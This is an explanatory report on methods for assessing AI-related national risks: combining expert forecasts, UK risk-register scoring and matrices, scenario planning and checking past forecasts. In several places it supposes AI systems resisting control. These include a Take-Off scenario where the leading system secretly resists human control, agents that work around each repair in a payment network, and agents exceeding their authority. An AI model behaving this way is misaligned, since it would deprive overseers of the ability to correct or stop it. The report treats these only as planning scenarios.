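| World Economic Forum | Over 1,300 leaders and experts | Severity compared with 32 other risks | 30th over two years, fifth over ten |
| Boulanin and colleagues | About 15 experts | Concern about political misuse, 0 to 5 | 14 gave it a 5 |

### Three ways to combine five answers

Saeri and colleagues report means, while the other two surveys that asked for probabilities report medians. This difference can make panels with identical views look different. Suppose five experts put the probability of the ministry's blackout at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 16.2%, but the median (the middle answer) is 10%.

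The third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The five answers become 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 9, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Multiplying 999 × 99 × 9 × 4 × 1 gives 3,560,436, whose fifth root is about 20.4. The geometric mean is therefore 1 to 20.4, or a probability of 4.7%.

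| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 16.2% | 10% | 4.7% |
| The lowest changes from 0.1% to 0.001% | 16.2% | 10% | 1.9% |
| The highest changes from 50% to 90% | 24.2% | 10% | 7.1% |

The mean is right if the ministry believes that one of the five experts is correct and has no idea which. It is also the natural choice for calculating expected losses. But one high answer can dominate the mean, and some people say 50% when they mean that they don't know.

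A typing error or a deliberately extreme answer barely affects the median, but the medians for separate causes may not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three experts each see a 30% chance of disaster, but one expects it only from cyberattack, another only from a biological weapon and the third only from loss of control. The median for each cause is zero, although all three experts think the total is 30%.

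The geometric mean reflects the difference between answers of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubled every expert's odds, the geometric mean of those odds would also double, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean would rise by only 64%. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however worried the other experts are.

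The mean seems best for estimating expected losses, once someone has checked the extreme answers for mistakes. The median and the middle half of the answers better describe what a panel thinks. If the choice of method would change the decision, the ministry should see all three results.

The margin of error shows how precisely a survey estimates the experts' average answer, not how much they disagree. Saeri and colleagues report an average of 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. A larger panel would narrow that interval even if its members disagreed just as much.

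### Checking forecasters against results

The most direct way to judge forecasters is to compare their past forecasts with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8²) if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a forum post, gives superforecasters a score of 0.081 on one set of questions and the language model GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101. Scores are comparable only on similar questions, because anyone can score well on easy ones.

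Publishing forecasts before the outcome is known also helps. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, an online forecasting community and AI systems, and tracks which questions have since closed. Only six of the questions have expert estimates, too few to judge the experts' accuracy.

AI experts have tended to be too cautious about progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A later forecast also seems likely to be too low. In April and May 2026, the institute's panel estimated the longest software task on METR's scale that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours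 when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so the forecast left room for only 18 minutes of growth in the nearly eight months remaining.

Forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in the laboratory trial, expecting 27% when only 5% did. The same person can underestimate a model's test scores and overestimate what people will manage to do with it, so low forecasts of test scores don't justify raising every estimate of catastrophe. An assessor should instead check forecasters' accuracy on questions as close as possible to the one that matters.

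Even a good track record is weak evidence that an expert's probability for a rare disaster is accurate, just as 40 years without a flood could not establish the riverside town's true risk. A yearly risk such as the 0.3% that specialists gave for a human-caused epidemic would take centuries to check directly.

A panel can still answer related questions that will close sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the FBI to report $25 billion in losses from cybercrime for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion for 2025. The ministry could likewise ask its panel how many attackers will get into the control systems of the country's power companies in 2027. It could then compare the answers with the companies' reports long before the blackout question closes.

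## Scoring and ranking the risks

If a panel puts the chance of an AI-assisted blackout at 10%, ministers still have to weigh it against floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks, because money spent on one danger can't be spent on the others. The British government makes this comparison in its National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It published the first register in 2008 and the latest, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

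### How officials score a risk

Officials first decide whether a risk belongs in the register. According to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025), the threshold is a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. Officials choose a representative range of emergencies rather than listing everything that could go wrong, since different emergencies can require the same preparations. For example, a hospital needs the same generators whether a storm or a hacker has cut off its electricity.

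The department responsible for the risk then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, leaving out highly unlikely variations. It estimates the scenario's likelihood and impact only after officials have agreed on the scenario. An older internal note, available from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), says officials send departments a spreadsheet to fill in at this point. The order matters because every later estimate is for the chosen scenario. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario was an illness like influenza, and the Inquiry later concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

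Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two if it is a deliberate attack. Officials use the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats change faster. They weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and express the result as a percentage.

The department scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It then combines these into one overall score. The table shows the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

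| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost | Word for the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions | Catastrophic |

Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts review the results for gaps in the evidence and inconsistent scoring, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and the register's page on each risk shows the uncertainty as lines extending from a dot.

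Finally, the risks go on a matrix with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The public matrix shows only a group average for some of the most sensitive risks, so readers can't see which kind of attack on infrastructure worries officials most.

The two time periods make the columns less comparable. If the chance of an attack stays constant, a 5–25% chance over two years is the same as a 12–51% chance over five. If officials assessed cyberattacks over five years, as they do floods, any attack with more than about an 11% chance over two years would move into the top column.

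### What changed in July 2026

The 2026 register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). New entries cover interference in democratic processes, cyberattacks on data and water infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, and a "digital resilience failure" like the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. Others cover disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network. Defence Online also lists cyberattacks on police systems as a new entry, and reports that the government dropped the threat to Russian gas supplies from the register because the UK now depends on them less.

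The three new cyberattack entries all have a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

| Target | Worst-case scenario | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt shared data centres and steal customers' data | Days to weeks, but years to restore some information |
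| Water | Attackers install destructive software, and a water company can no longer see or control its systems | Several months |
| Police | Investigations collapse, staff are at risk and officers lose access to intelligence | Several days for the worst effects, months for the rest |

According to the magazine, "moderate" means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. These figures describe a level of the scale and are not forecasts for each attack. A scenario that kills hardly anyone can get the same overall score if it disrupts essential services.

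The register's 5–25% is for a worst-case attack that succeeds, so it is also consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's "highly likely" forecast of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure by 2028, which includes failed attacks.

The entry on democratic interference covers attacks on election infrastructure, a worsening online information space, intimidation of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, and foreign involvement in any of these. Such interference may cause no deaths, so its score has to depend mostly on judgements about public behaviour, security and international relations, which are harder to check than a death count.

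Impact scores can change greatly when officials revise them. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) gave failure of the water supply an impact score of 1, the lowest, and the score was the same in 2025. In 2026 it rose to 5, because further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than officials had anticipated. On the scale for deaths, that is a change from fewer than ten to more than a thousand. Officials misjudged the impact of losing a system that engineers have run for well over a century, so first attempts to score the impact of AI could easily be just as wrong.

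### Why AI is mostly a cause in the register

The register lists emergencies. AI can make many emergencies more likely but is not one itself, so it is in the separate Chronic Risks Analysis. The UK government says that AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. AI's effect therefore belongs in the estimated likelihood of each cyberattack. Whenever a department updates an entry in the register, it must provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI make that emergency worse.

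In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios were in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's AI Risk Register, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. Loss of control is not among the new entries described in the government's July guide.

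One reason for this arrangement is that the science department employs the AI Security Institute's specialists. Another is that it would be hard to write a single reasonable worst case for something that has never happened on a national scale. But a sudden loss of control fits the government's definition of an acute risk, a distinct event that needs an emergency response. If AI agents got into a payment network and kept returning, the Treasury, the banks and the police would have to respond, and they plan from the national register.

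The new entry on digital failure covers some of the same consequences as a loss of control of AI, including the shutdown of communications, emergency services and financial systems. But it draws on the CrowdStrike outage, in which nothing resisted the engineers' repairs. Planners who prepare for that kind of failure could underestimate how long it would take to remove AI agents that work around each repair. An assessor could add a loss-of-control scenario to the national register with a very wide uncertainty range, which would at least let planners compare it with other emergencies.

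### Two invented risks on the matrix

Suppose a country faces an attack on data centres and a national blackout, with the following chances over the same five years.

| | Attack on data centres | National blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5–25% (score 4) | 1–5% (score 3) |
| Cost | £100 million–£1 billion (score 3) | £10 billion–£100 billion (score 5) |
| Lowest expected loss | £5 million | £100 million |
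| Highest expected loss | £250 million | £5 billion |

The two risks are one column and two rows apart on the matrix. Their positions alone don't show which has the higher expected loss, because the ranges overlap. The attack's expected loss could be anywhere from 2.5 times the blackout's (£250 million against £100 million) to a thousandth of it (£5 million against £5 billion).

The overlap matters less than it seems to. Each step up in likelihood multiplies the chance by about five, and each step up in cost is a tenfold increase. The blackout is one step lower in likelihood and two steps higher in cost, so its expected loss is typically about 20 times as high (100 ÷ 5). The middle values for expected loss are about £707 million for the blackout and £35 million for the other risk. If we assume every position within each box is equally likely, the blackout has the higher expected loss in more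 than 99% of cases.

Many organisations that use a matrix multiply the two scores to rank their risks. That gives 12 for the attack and 15 for the blackout, so a twentyfold difference shrinks to 25%. The method can also reverse the order of two risks. A 30% chance of losing £50 million scores 5 × 2 = 10, and a 0.1% chance of losing £50 billion scores 1 × 5 = 5. The expected losses are £15 million and £50 million, so the second risk has half the score but more than three times the expected loss. The public register avoids this mistake by showing the two scores separately, but readers can still multiply them.

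### Cox's criticisms

The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and sometimes rates the smaller of two risks higher. Where frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. National risks often follow this pattern, with small floods being common and pandemics rare.

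Cox also pointed out that two people can put the same risk in different boxes, because words such as "severe" are open to interpretation and the consequences are uncertain. The British matrix is less open to this objection because its bands have numbers, but those numbers contain value judgements. Nine deaths count the same as £10 million at the bottom of the "limited" band, or about £1.1 million per death, while 1,000 deaths count the same as £10 billion at the bottom of the "catastrophic" band, or £10 million per death. This is because the bands for money grow tenfold at each step, and those for deaths grow about fivefold.

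The open-ended top band is a particular problem for AI. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, but an accident that killed 1,001 would get the same score for deaths. A department could not tell from a score of 5 whether an AI-enabled epidemic would kill two thousand people or two million.

A government also can't decide where to spend money from a matrix alone, because the matrix leaves out what protection costs and how well it works. Suppose £10 million could either halve the risk to data centres or reduce the blackout risk by 1%. At the middle values, the money would prevent about £18 million of expected losses from the attack or £7 million from the blackout. The government should protect the data centres first, although the blackout is the larger risk.

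### Why governments keep matrices, and what they could add

A matrix gives a fire chief and a minister the same picture of nearly a hundred risks, and they can read it in a minute. Filling it in makes each department commit to a scenario and a percentage, which outsiders can challenge. The wide bands also suit the poor evidence behind many scores. If experts' answers run from 2% to 4%, a band of 1–5% reflects their uncertainty better than a figure of 2.7%. The government uses the register mainly to decide what it must be able to do in an emergency, such as provide water to a city, and a rough ranking is often enough for that.

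These are good reasons to publish a matrix, but not to base every decision on one. A fully quantitative assessment estimates a range of possible losses and how likely each one is. Analysts often summarise it with the 1-in-100 loss, which has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in a year. The UK government's *The value of resilience* puts this loss from cyber disruption at more than £230 million for a mid-sized financial firm and almost £466 million for a large one. A firm has no significant losses in many of the modelled years, so its average loss is a poor guide to how much it could lose in a bad year.

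The choice of summary can reverse a ranking. Suppose the attack on data centres has a 10% chance of happening and would cost £300 million, while the blackout has a 2% chance and would cost £30 billion.

| Summary | Attack on data centres | National blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £30 million | £600 million |
| Loss with a 1-in-20 chance | £300 million | Nothing |
| Loss with a 1-in-100 chance | £300 million | £30 billion |

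A treasury that prepared only for 1-in-20 losses would ignore the blackout. If it looked only at expected losses, it might set aside £600 million, a fiftieth of what it would need if the blackout happened.

Cyberattack is the AI-related risk best suited to quantitative modelling, because investigators have records of past incidents to put into a model of the attack's steps. For loss of control, almost every figure would be a guess, and a precise-looking result could mislead ministers more than a wide box on the matrix would. The sensible compromise is to keep the matrix as a summary and record the numbers behind each dot: the lowest and highest plausible likelihood and cost, the expected loss, and the loss in a very bad case. If changing a single assumption reverses the order of two risks, the assessor should report them as tied.

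### An Australian attempt to score AI directly

Australia has no public national risk assessment of its own, so researchers there borrowed the British method and applied it to AI. They describe the results in The Strategist's *AI's National-Security Risks Are Falling Through the Gaps* (2025). Sixty-four experts in AI and governance assessed five threats:

- unreliable AI agents, such as one that makes up facts
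- agents that pursue other goals or exceed their authority
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack and biological weapons
- loss of control by an AI laboratory

The experts ranked easier access to dangerous capabilities first. They gave it a 40–50% chance of causing at least "moderate" harm within five years, compared with 10–20% for loss of control. If easier access did cause such harm, they expected 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in economic damage a year. Between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the threat, considered the Australian government's current measures inadequate. The researchers, who want more regulation of AI developers, conclude that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences, and that all five threats exceed traditional dangers such as attacks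 on public transport.

The ranking of the five threats is useful, but the comparison with British risks uses different definitions of "moderate" harm. The study's threshold is ten deaths or just over A$20 million (about £10 million), while the British register's is 41 deaths or £100 million. Adjusting for Australia's smaller population would lower the British threshold only to about 16 deaths. A single bad cyberattack can cost more than A$20 million, so a 40–50% chance of that much harm is easy to believe, but it is little evidence of the risk from biological weapons.

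A larger difference is that the British figure for a pandemic is the chance of one specific worst case, in which up to half the population falls ill, while the Australian figure for loss of control is the chance of any harm above a fairly low threshold. The British figure would be close to 100% if it were instead the chance that some outbreak of disease would kill ten people within five years.

The time period also matters, because the British register would assess the deliberate misuse of dangerous capabilities over two years. A 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two, which would move the threat from the top likelihood band to the one below. None of this shows that the experts were wrong to worry about AI. A repeat of the exercise could give them a written worst case for each threat, and use the same thresholds and periods for it as for the risks it is compared with.

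The five threats also overlap, so adding up their figures could count the same case twice. If a terrorist removed the safeguards from an open-weight model and used it to make a pathogen, the case would belong under both misuse of open-weight models and access to dangerous capabilities.

### One cause behind several entries

The Cabinet Office describes AI as bringing "large, overlapping risks" to the economy, jobs and social trust. An assessor can include AI's effect without double counting by estimating each emergency twice, with and without further progress in AI, and recording the difference in a separate column. The figures below are invented and cover two years.

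| Attack on | Likelihood without further AI progress | Likelihood with it | Cost if it happens | Expected loss | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6% | 9% | £500 million | £45 million | £15 million |
| Data centres | 8% | 12% | £400 million | £48 million | £16 million |
| Police systems | 5% | 6% | £300 million | £18 million | £3 million |
| Total | | | | £111 million | £34 million |

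The £34 million is already included in the £111 million. If another department added an entry for "AI-enabled cyberattack" worth £34 million, the total would wrongly rise to £145 million. The column is still useful because it shows how much a measure aimed at AI, such as limiting access to the most capable hacking models, could save across all three entries.

It also shows that AI raises the total expected loss by 44%, from £77 million to £111 million. The matrix would miss this change because all three attacks stay in the 5–25% band. With bands this wide, AI could double the likelihood of dozens of risks without changing any of their scores. Departments that have to explain how AI affects their risks should therefore publish the percentage-point change in likelihood as well as the score, where secrecy allows.

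Adding up expected losses is correct even when the risks are connected, but the total doesn't show how likely the emergencies are to happen in the same period. If the three attacks were independent, the chance of all three within two years would be 0.09 × 0.12 × 0.06, or about 0.065%. Suppose instead that a powerful hacking tool has a 5% chance of becoming freely available, and that each attack would then have a 60% chance of happening. If the overall likelihoods stay at 9%, 12% and 6%, the expected loss is still £111 million, but the chance of all three attacks rises to about 1.1%, roughly 17 times as high.

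British registers have been weak on connections between risks. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* criticised the 2023 edition for using the word "cascading" only twice in connection with linked failures. In *National Security*, a written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) states that the government now encourages officials to identify linked and compound risks at every update.

A combined emergency should have its own scenario, but its expected loss should include only the additional harm that the combination causes. The three attacks might do £2 billion more damage together than separately, for instance because police without working computers could not organise water deliveries. The extra expected loss would then be 1.1% of £2 billion, or £22 million, bringing the correct total to £133 million. Entering the full cost of all three attacks again under the combined scenario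 would count £1.2 billion of damage twice.

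## Planning with scenarios and checking past assessments

A rough probability is often good enough for a decision. Suppose a backup system costs £20 million a year and would prevent a loss of £400 million. It is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 5% a year. If experts' estimates run from 6% to 30%, the government should buy the backup despite the disagreement. If they run from 1% to 30%, the estimates aren't enough to decide whether to buy it. A probability is too weak to guide a decision when the credible range includes the point where the decision would change and nobody can narrow that range in time.

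Much about AI in 2030 is uncertain. The International AI Safety Report 2026 considers a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). It also finds little systematic data on how common or severe most harms from AI are. An assessor facing this uncertainty can write scenarios, which are detailed and consistent descriptions of different futures, and work out how a plan would do in each without having to know which will happen.

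### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

British officials developed their first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts (Government Office for Science, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, 2024). They listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five "critical" ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. They gave each critical uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, combinations.

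The officials then checked every pair of outcomes from different uncertainties and ruled out those that could not plausibly occur together, a method called morphological analysis. Ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

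The Government Office for Science admits that the two-way split was "unrealistically binary" and that it worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit. It also left out any largely benign future because it wanted difficult tests for policy.

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a revised set of scenarios. It treated job displacement as a separate uncertainty from the use of AI, which brought the total to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. A 5 means the safest outcome for security but the most jobs lost for displacement.

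| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, the AI market has fallen in 2028, and organisations give AI little freedom to act | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Open-weight models nearly match the best, so AI is cheap and attackers often beat defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
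| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people still direct it and the economy booms | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies dominate, AI replaces many office workers, and profits go abroad | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

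The scores are rough. Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex, so a difference of one point means little. The scores are also relative to 2026, so a scenario can score 1 for capability even if AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

The office gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also decided against giving likelihoods. CFG started from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations, and wanted no more than about ten scenarios. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. The share of scenarios in which something happens is therefore not its probability. Unemployment reaches recession levels or higher in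 two of the five British scenarios, but that doesn't make it 40% likely.

### One foreign supplier in five futures

Amazon and Microsoft provide as much as 80% of the cloud services that the British government buys, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science, innovation and technology committee, says that American law gives Washington a "kill switch". She cites recent White House decisions to block Anthropic and OpenAI from sharing tools with Britain. In an earlier case, described in Computer Weekly's *UK reliance on US big tech companies is ‘national security risk’*, Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after American sanctions. This shows how a government could act through a supplier, though blocking one official's email is much less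 drastic than shutting down an ally's tax system.

Suppose that in 2027 the tax authority plans to sign a ten-year contract with one American company, whose AI will answer taxpayers' questions and draft decisions. Officials can test this plan against each scenario.

| Scenario | What happens to the plan | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | The service works, but competition cuts prices and the authority is still paying those of 2027 | A price review every two years |
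| Open Frontier | Cheaper models could do the job, and cyberattacks interrupt the service | A right to switch, and data in a form other systems can read |
| Augmented Growth | The service works well until an outage, when staff who depend on it struggle | Guaranteed computing capacity, and regular practice without AI |
| Transformation Economy | The supplier has one serious rival, and Washington can attach political conditions to access | An older model on the government's own computers, and joint bargaining with allies |
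| Take-Off | Britain gets the best models months late, and the AI may be working against its users | Strict limits on what the AI can do alone, and staff who can run the service without it |

A second American supplier would protect the authority if the first went bankrupt or raised its prices, but not if Washington issued an order covering both. *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech* (2026), from the think tank IPPR, recommends writing a right to switch suppliers into contracts and forming an alliance of middle-sized powers to negotiate access. The right to switch is most useful in Open Frontier, where there are many alternatives, while the alliance matters more in Transformation Economy, where there are hardly any.

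Officials can also compare plans by their regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the cheapest plan in the same scenario. The invented costs below are in millions of pounds over five years and include the damage from any interruption. The fallback is an older model run on government computers, plus staff who practise working without AI.

| Plan | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
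|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 120 | 150 | 100 | 600 | 900 | 450 |
| One supplier and a fallback | 150 | 140 | 130 | 250 | 500 | 50 |
| A national system | 400 | 260 | 350 | 220 | 450 | 280 |

The fallback plan is the cheapest in only one scenario, but in the others it costs at most £50 million more than the cheapest plan. The single-supplier plan costs £450 million more than the cheapest in Take-Off, and the national system costs £280 million more in Slow Burn.

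This comparison can also make a poorly supported probability estimate useful. The fallback adds at most £30 million in the three milder scenarios and saves at least £350 million in the other two. It therefore lowers the average cost if the combined chance of futures like those two is above about 8% (30 ÷ 380). Ministers who disagree about whether that chance is 15% or 50% can still agree that the fallback lowers the average cost.

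### Warning signs and decision points

A warning sign is something measurable that is more likely in one scenario than in the others. Before they see the results, officials should choose the level that will trigger action, as with the indicators for slow change. The levels below are invented.

| Sign | Scenario it suggests | Level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the same work from other suppliers | Slow Burn or Open Frontier | Half the contract price | Renegotiate |
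| Lag of open-weight models behind the best | Transformation Economy | Nine months | Buy more computing capacity for the fallback |
| Companies whose models can do the job | Transformation Economy | Fewer than three | Start joint purchasing with allies |
| Delay before Britain gets a new American model | Take-Off | Three months, for two models in a row | Give the AI no new tasks, and test the fallback |

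Open-weight models lagged by about three months when the Government Office for Science wrote, compared with around 18 months in Transformation Economy. Delayed access has already begun to appear, since IPPR refers to recent American restrictions on using Anthropic's latest models abroad. The level in the table requires two delays in a row because a single restriction could be a temporary security measure.

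A decision point is the last date on which an action can still work. If the contract allows the authority to leave in April 2030 and a replacement takes 15 months to buy and test, officials must decide by January 2029.

Some actions have to start before any warning sign appears. If the fallback takes 18 months to build and a cut-off would come with six months' warning, the authority has to start building now. Renegotiating a price takes a few weeks, so the authority can wait until prices fall.

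Officials should also test the plan against sudden shocks. The office suggests considering a policy that fails, a trend that stops and an event nobody expected. Here, the contract's guarantees might prove unenforceable, the supplier might fall behind its rivals, or a war might cut the cables to its data centres.

### Vivid stories and convenient ones

People tend to find a detailed story more believable than a bare statement, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the chance of a break for any reason, and another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the two events together cannot be more likely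 than a break for any reason. Take-Off could mislead readers in the same way, because it combines many separate developments in one story.

The best protection is to ask about the consequence that matters to the plan, which here is the tax authority losing its supplier. Sanctions, war, bankruptcy or a damaged cable could each cause that loss, so it is more likely than any one story about how it happens. Ministers can then pay for a fallback without believing that the Take-Off scenario will happen. If experts also have to give probabilities, they should do so before they read the scenarios.

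A more serious objection is that officials can justify almost any policy by choosing scenarios that favour it. Without Transformation Economy and Take-Off in the cost table, the single-supplier plan's largest regret is £10 million and the fallback plan's is £30 million, so the recommendation reverses.

Even a reasonable selection can have this effect. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning, but assumed AI would be highly capable and used only the last three. Those three suit a study of how the health service should handle advanced AI. They would be a poor test of a plan to train fewer radiologists on the expectation that AI will read the scans, because that plan fails if progress slows.

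Departments can limit the problem by fixing the set of scenarios before anyone proposes a policy, letting an opponent of the policy add one, and publishing the result for every scenario, including those where the policy fails. The office already wants its scenarios to serve as a common baseline across government. Choosing scenarios will still require some judgement, and CFG acknowledges that people differ on what is plausible or relevant. The British scenarios also include no new action by the UK government. This makes them useful for testing policies, but it can make intervention look better than it is, because readers see the problems that arise without intervention but not the downsides of intervening.

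### Preparing to respond to any future

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, relies less on imagining particular futures. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends that the US government develop the ability to notice new dangers early, change policy quickly and contain incidents. To notice dangers early, CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to lead the government's work on AI risks. It also wants more information from developers and stronger protection for whistleblowers. For incidents, it recommends regular exercises that include companies, and a review after each real incident.

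Its proposals for quick policy changes come closest to scenario planning. Officials would prepare contingency plans for AI risks so that they could act faster when a risk appeared. They would also draft a plan to require developers to share information and test for dangerous capabilities, in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. Such a plan needs a trigger agreed in advance, for example a developer reporting two serious incidents more than a week late. Otherwise, while the danger grows, officials and companies will argue about whether the voluntary system has failed.

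This approach helps even when the scenarios are wrong, because a practised team and an up-to-date contact list are useful in many emergencies that nobody described. For example, OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an Australian mailbox meant for tips from the public. An agreed contact would have saved days, whatever the cause of the breach.

But fast reactions can't replace measures that take years. CNAS itself warns against waiting to see what happens, because effective protections take time to develop. In the tax example, an exercise in which the AI stops working would show how long staff need to restore the service. If they need three weeks, the authority still has to pay for a fallback. Preparedness also competes for money with visible services, and a team that has had no emergency for five years is easy to cut. A scenario can help defend the team's budget by showing what the team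 is for.

### Marking the forecast of 2023

In October 2023 the UK Government published a forecast, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. It expresses likelihood in words, on a scale like the NCSC's, where "unlikely" means 25–35% and "almost certain" means 95–100%. Checking the forecast shows how accurate it was and which kinds of statement are worth including in an assessment. The marks below are judgements based on public evidence.

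| Possible outcome | Stated chance | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress slows | 25–35% | Right to doubt it | The length of tasks AI could complete kept doubling about every seven months |
| Open models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | Right to doubt it | Commercial models stayed ahead, though only by about three months |
| AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | Right to doubt it, narrowly | AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the espionage campaign of September 2025 |
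| The race between developers intensifies | 95–100% | Right | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
| Criminals use AI to make scams, ransomware and other crimes more frequent and sophisticated | 80–90% | Probably right | North Korean operatives used AI to get jobs at large American companies by fraud, but nobody has measured all the crimes listed |
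| Less skilled attackers manage attacks that were beyond them before | 95–100% | Uncertain | The clearest case in the US auditors' report came in February 2026, just after the period |
| Risks nobody anticipated appear | 95–100% | Right, but hard to get wrong | People came to harm after relying on chatbots for emotional support, which is not on the paper's list |
| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None | Leaning wrong, but vague | AI had less visible effect on the elections of 2024 than many feared |
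| Synthetic media become a large proportion of online content by 2026 | None ("could") | Impossible to mark | Nobody defined "large" |

The first four rows are clear enough to score. Using the middle of each range gives a Brier score of about 0.05, much better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. This is a good result on a small and fairly easy set of questions. We can infer little from it about the judgements on trust and democracy, which may matter more to ministers and are mostly too vague to score.

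Even a correct forecast can mislead. Officials who read in 2023 that AI was unlikely to "fully automate" hacking might have concluded that they had plenty of time. Two years later, AI was doing most of the work in a real campaign. A forecast of how much of an attack AI could carry out would have been more useful. The paper's forecast about terrorism, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. It rates it as almost certain that physical supply chains will remain "an impediment" to sophisticated attacks, which would be true even if the impediment shrank to almost nothing.

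The dates are ambiguous too. "By 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and another passage refers to "the next 18 months", which ended in about April 2025. The espionage campaign took place in September, so even if AI had carried it out without human help, the government could still have claimed that its forecast was right.

Writers can prevent most of this by putting a number, a date and a method of measurement in each judgement. The officials wrote that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content. They might instead have given a 60% chance that AI would have written most of the text on at least a quarter of a random sample of 10,000 new English web pages in January 2026. They would also have had to say how they would identify AI text, since unreliable detection could make even this forecast impossible to check.

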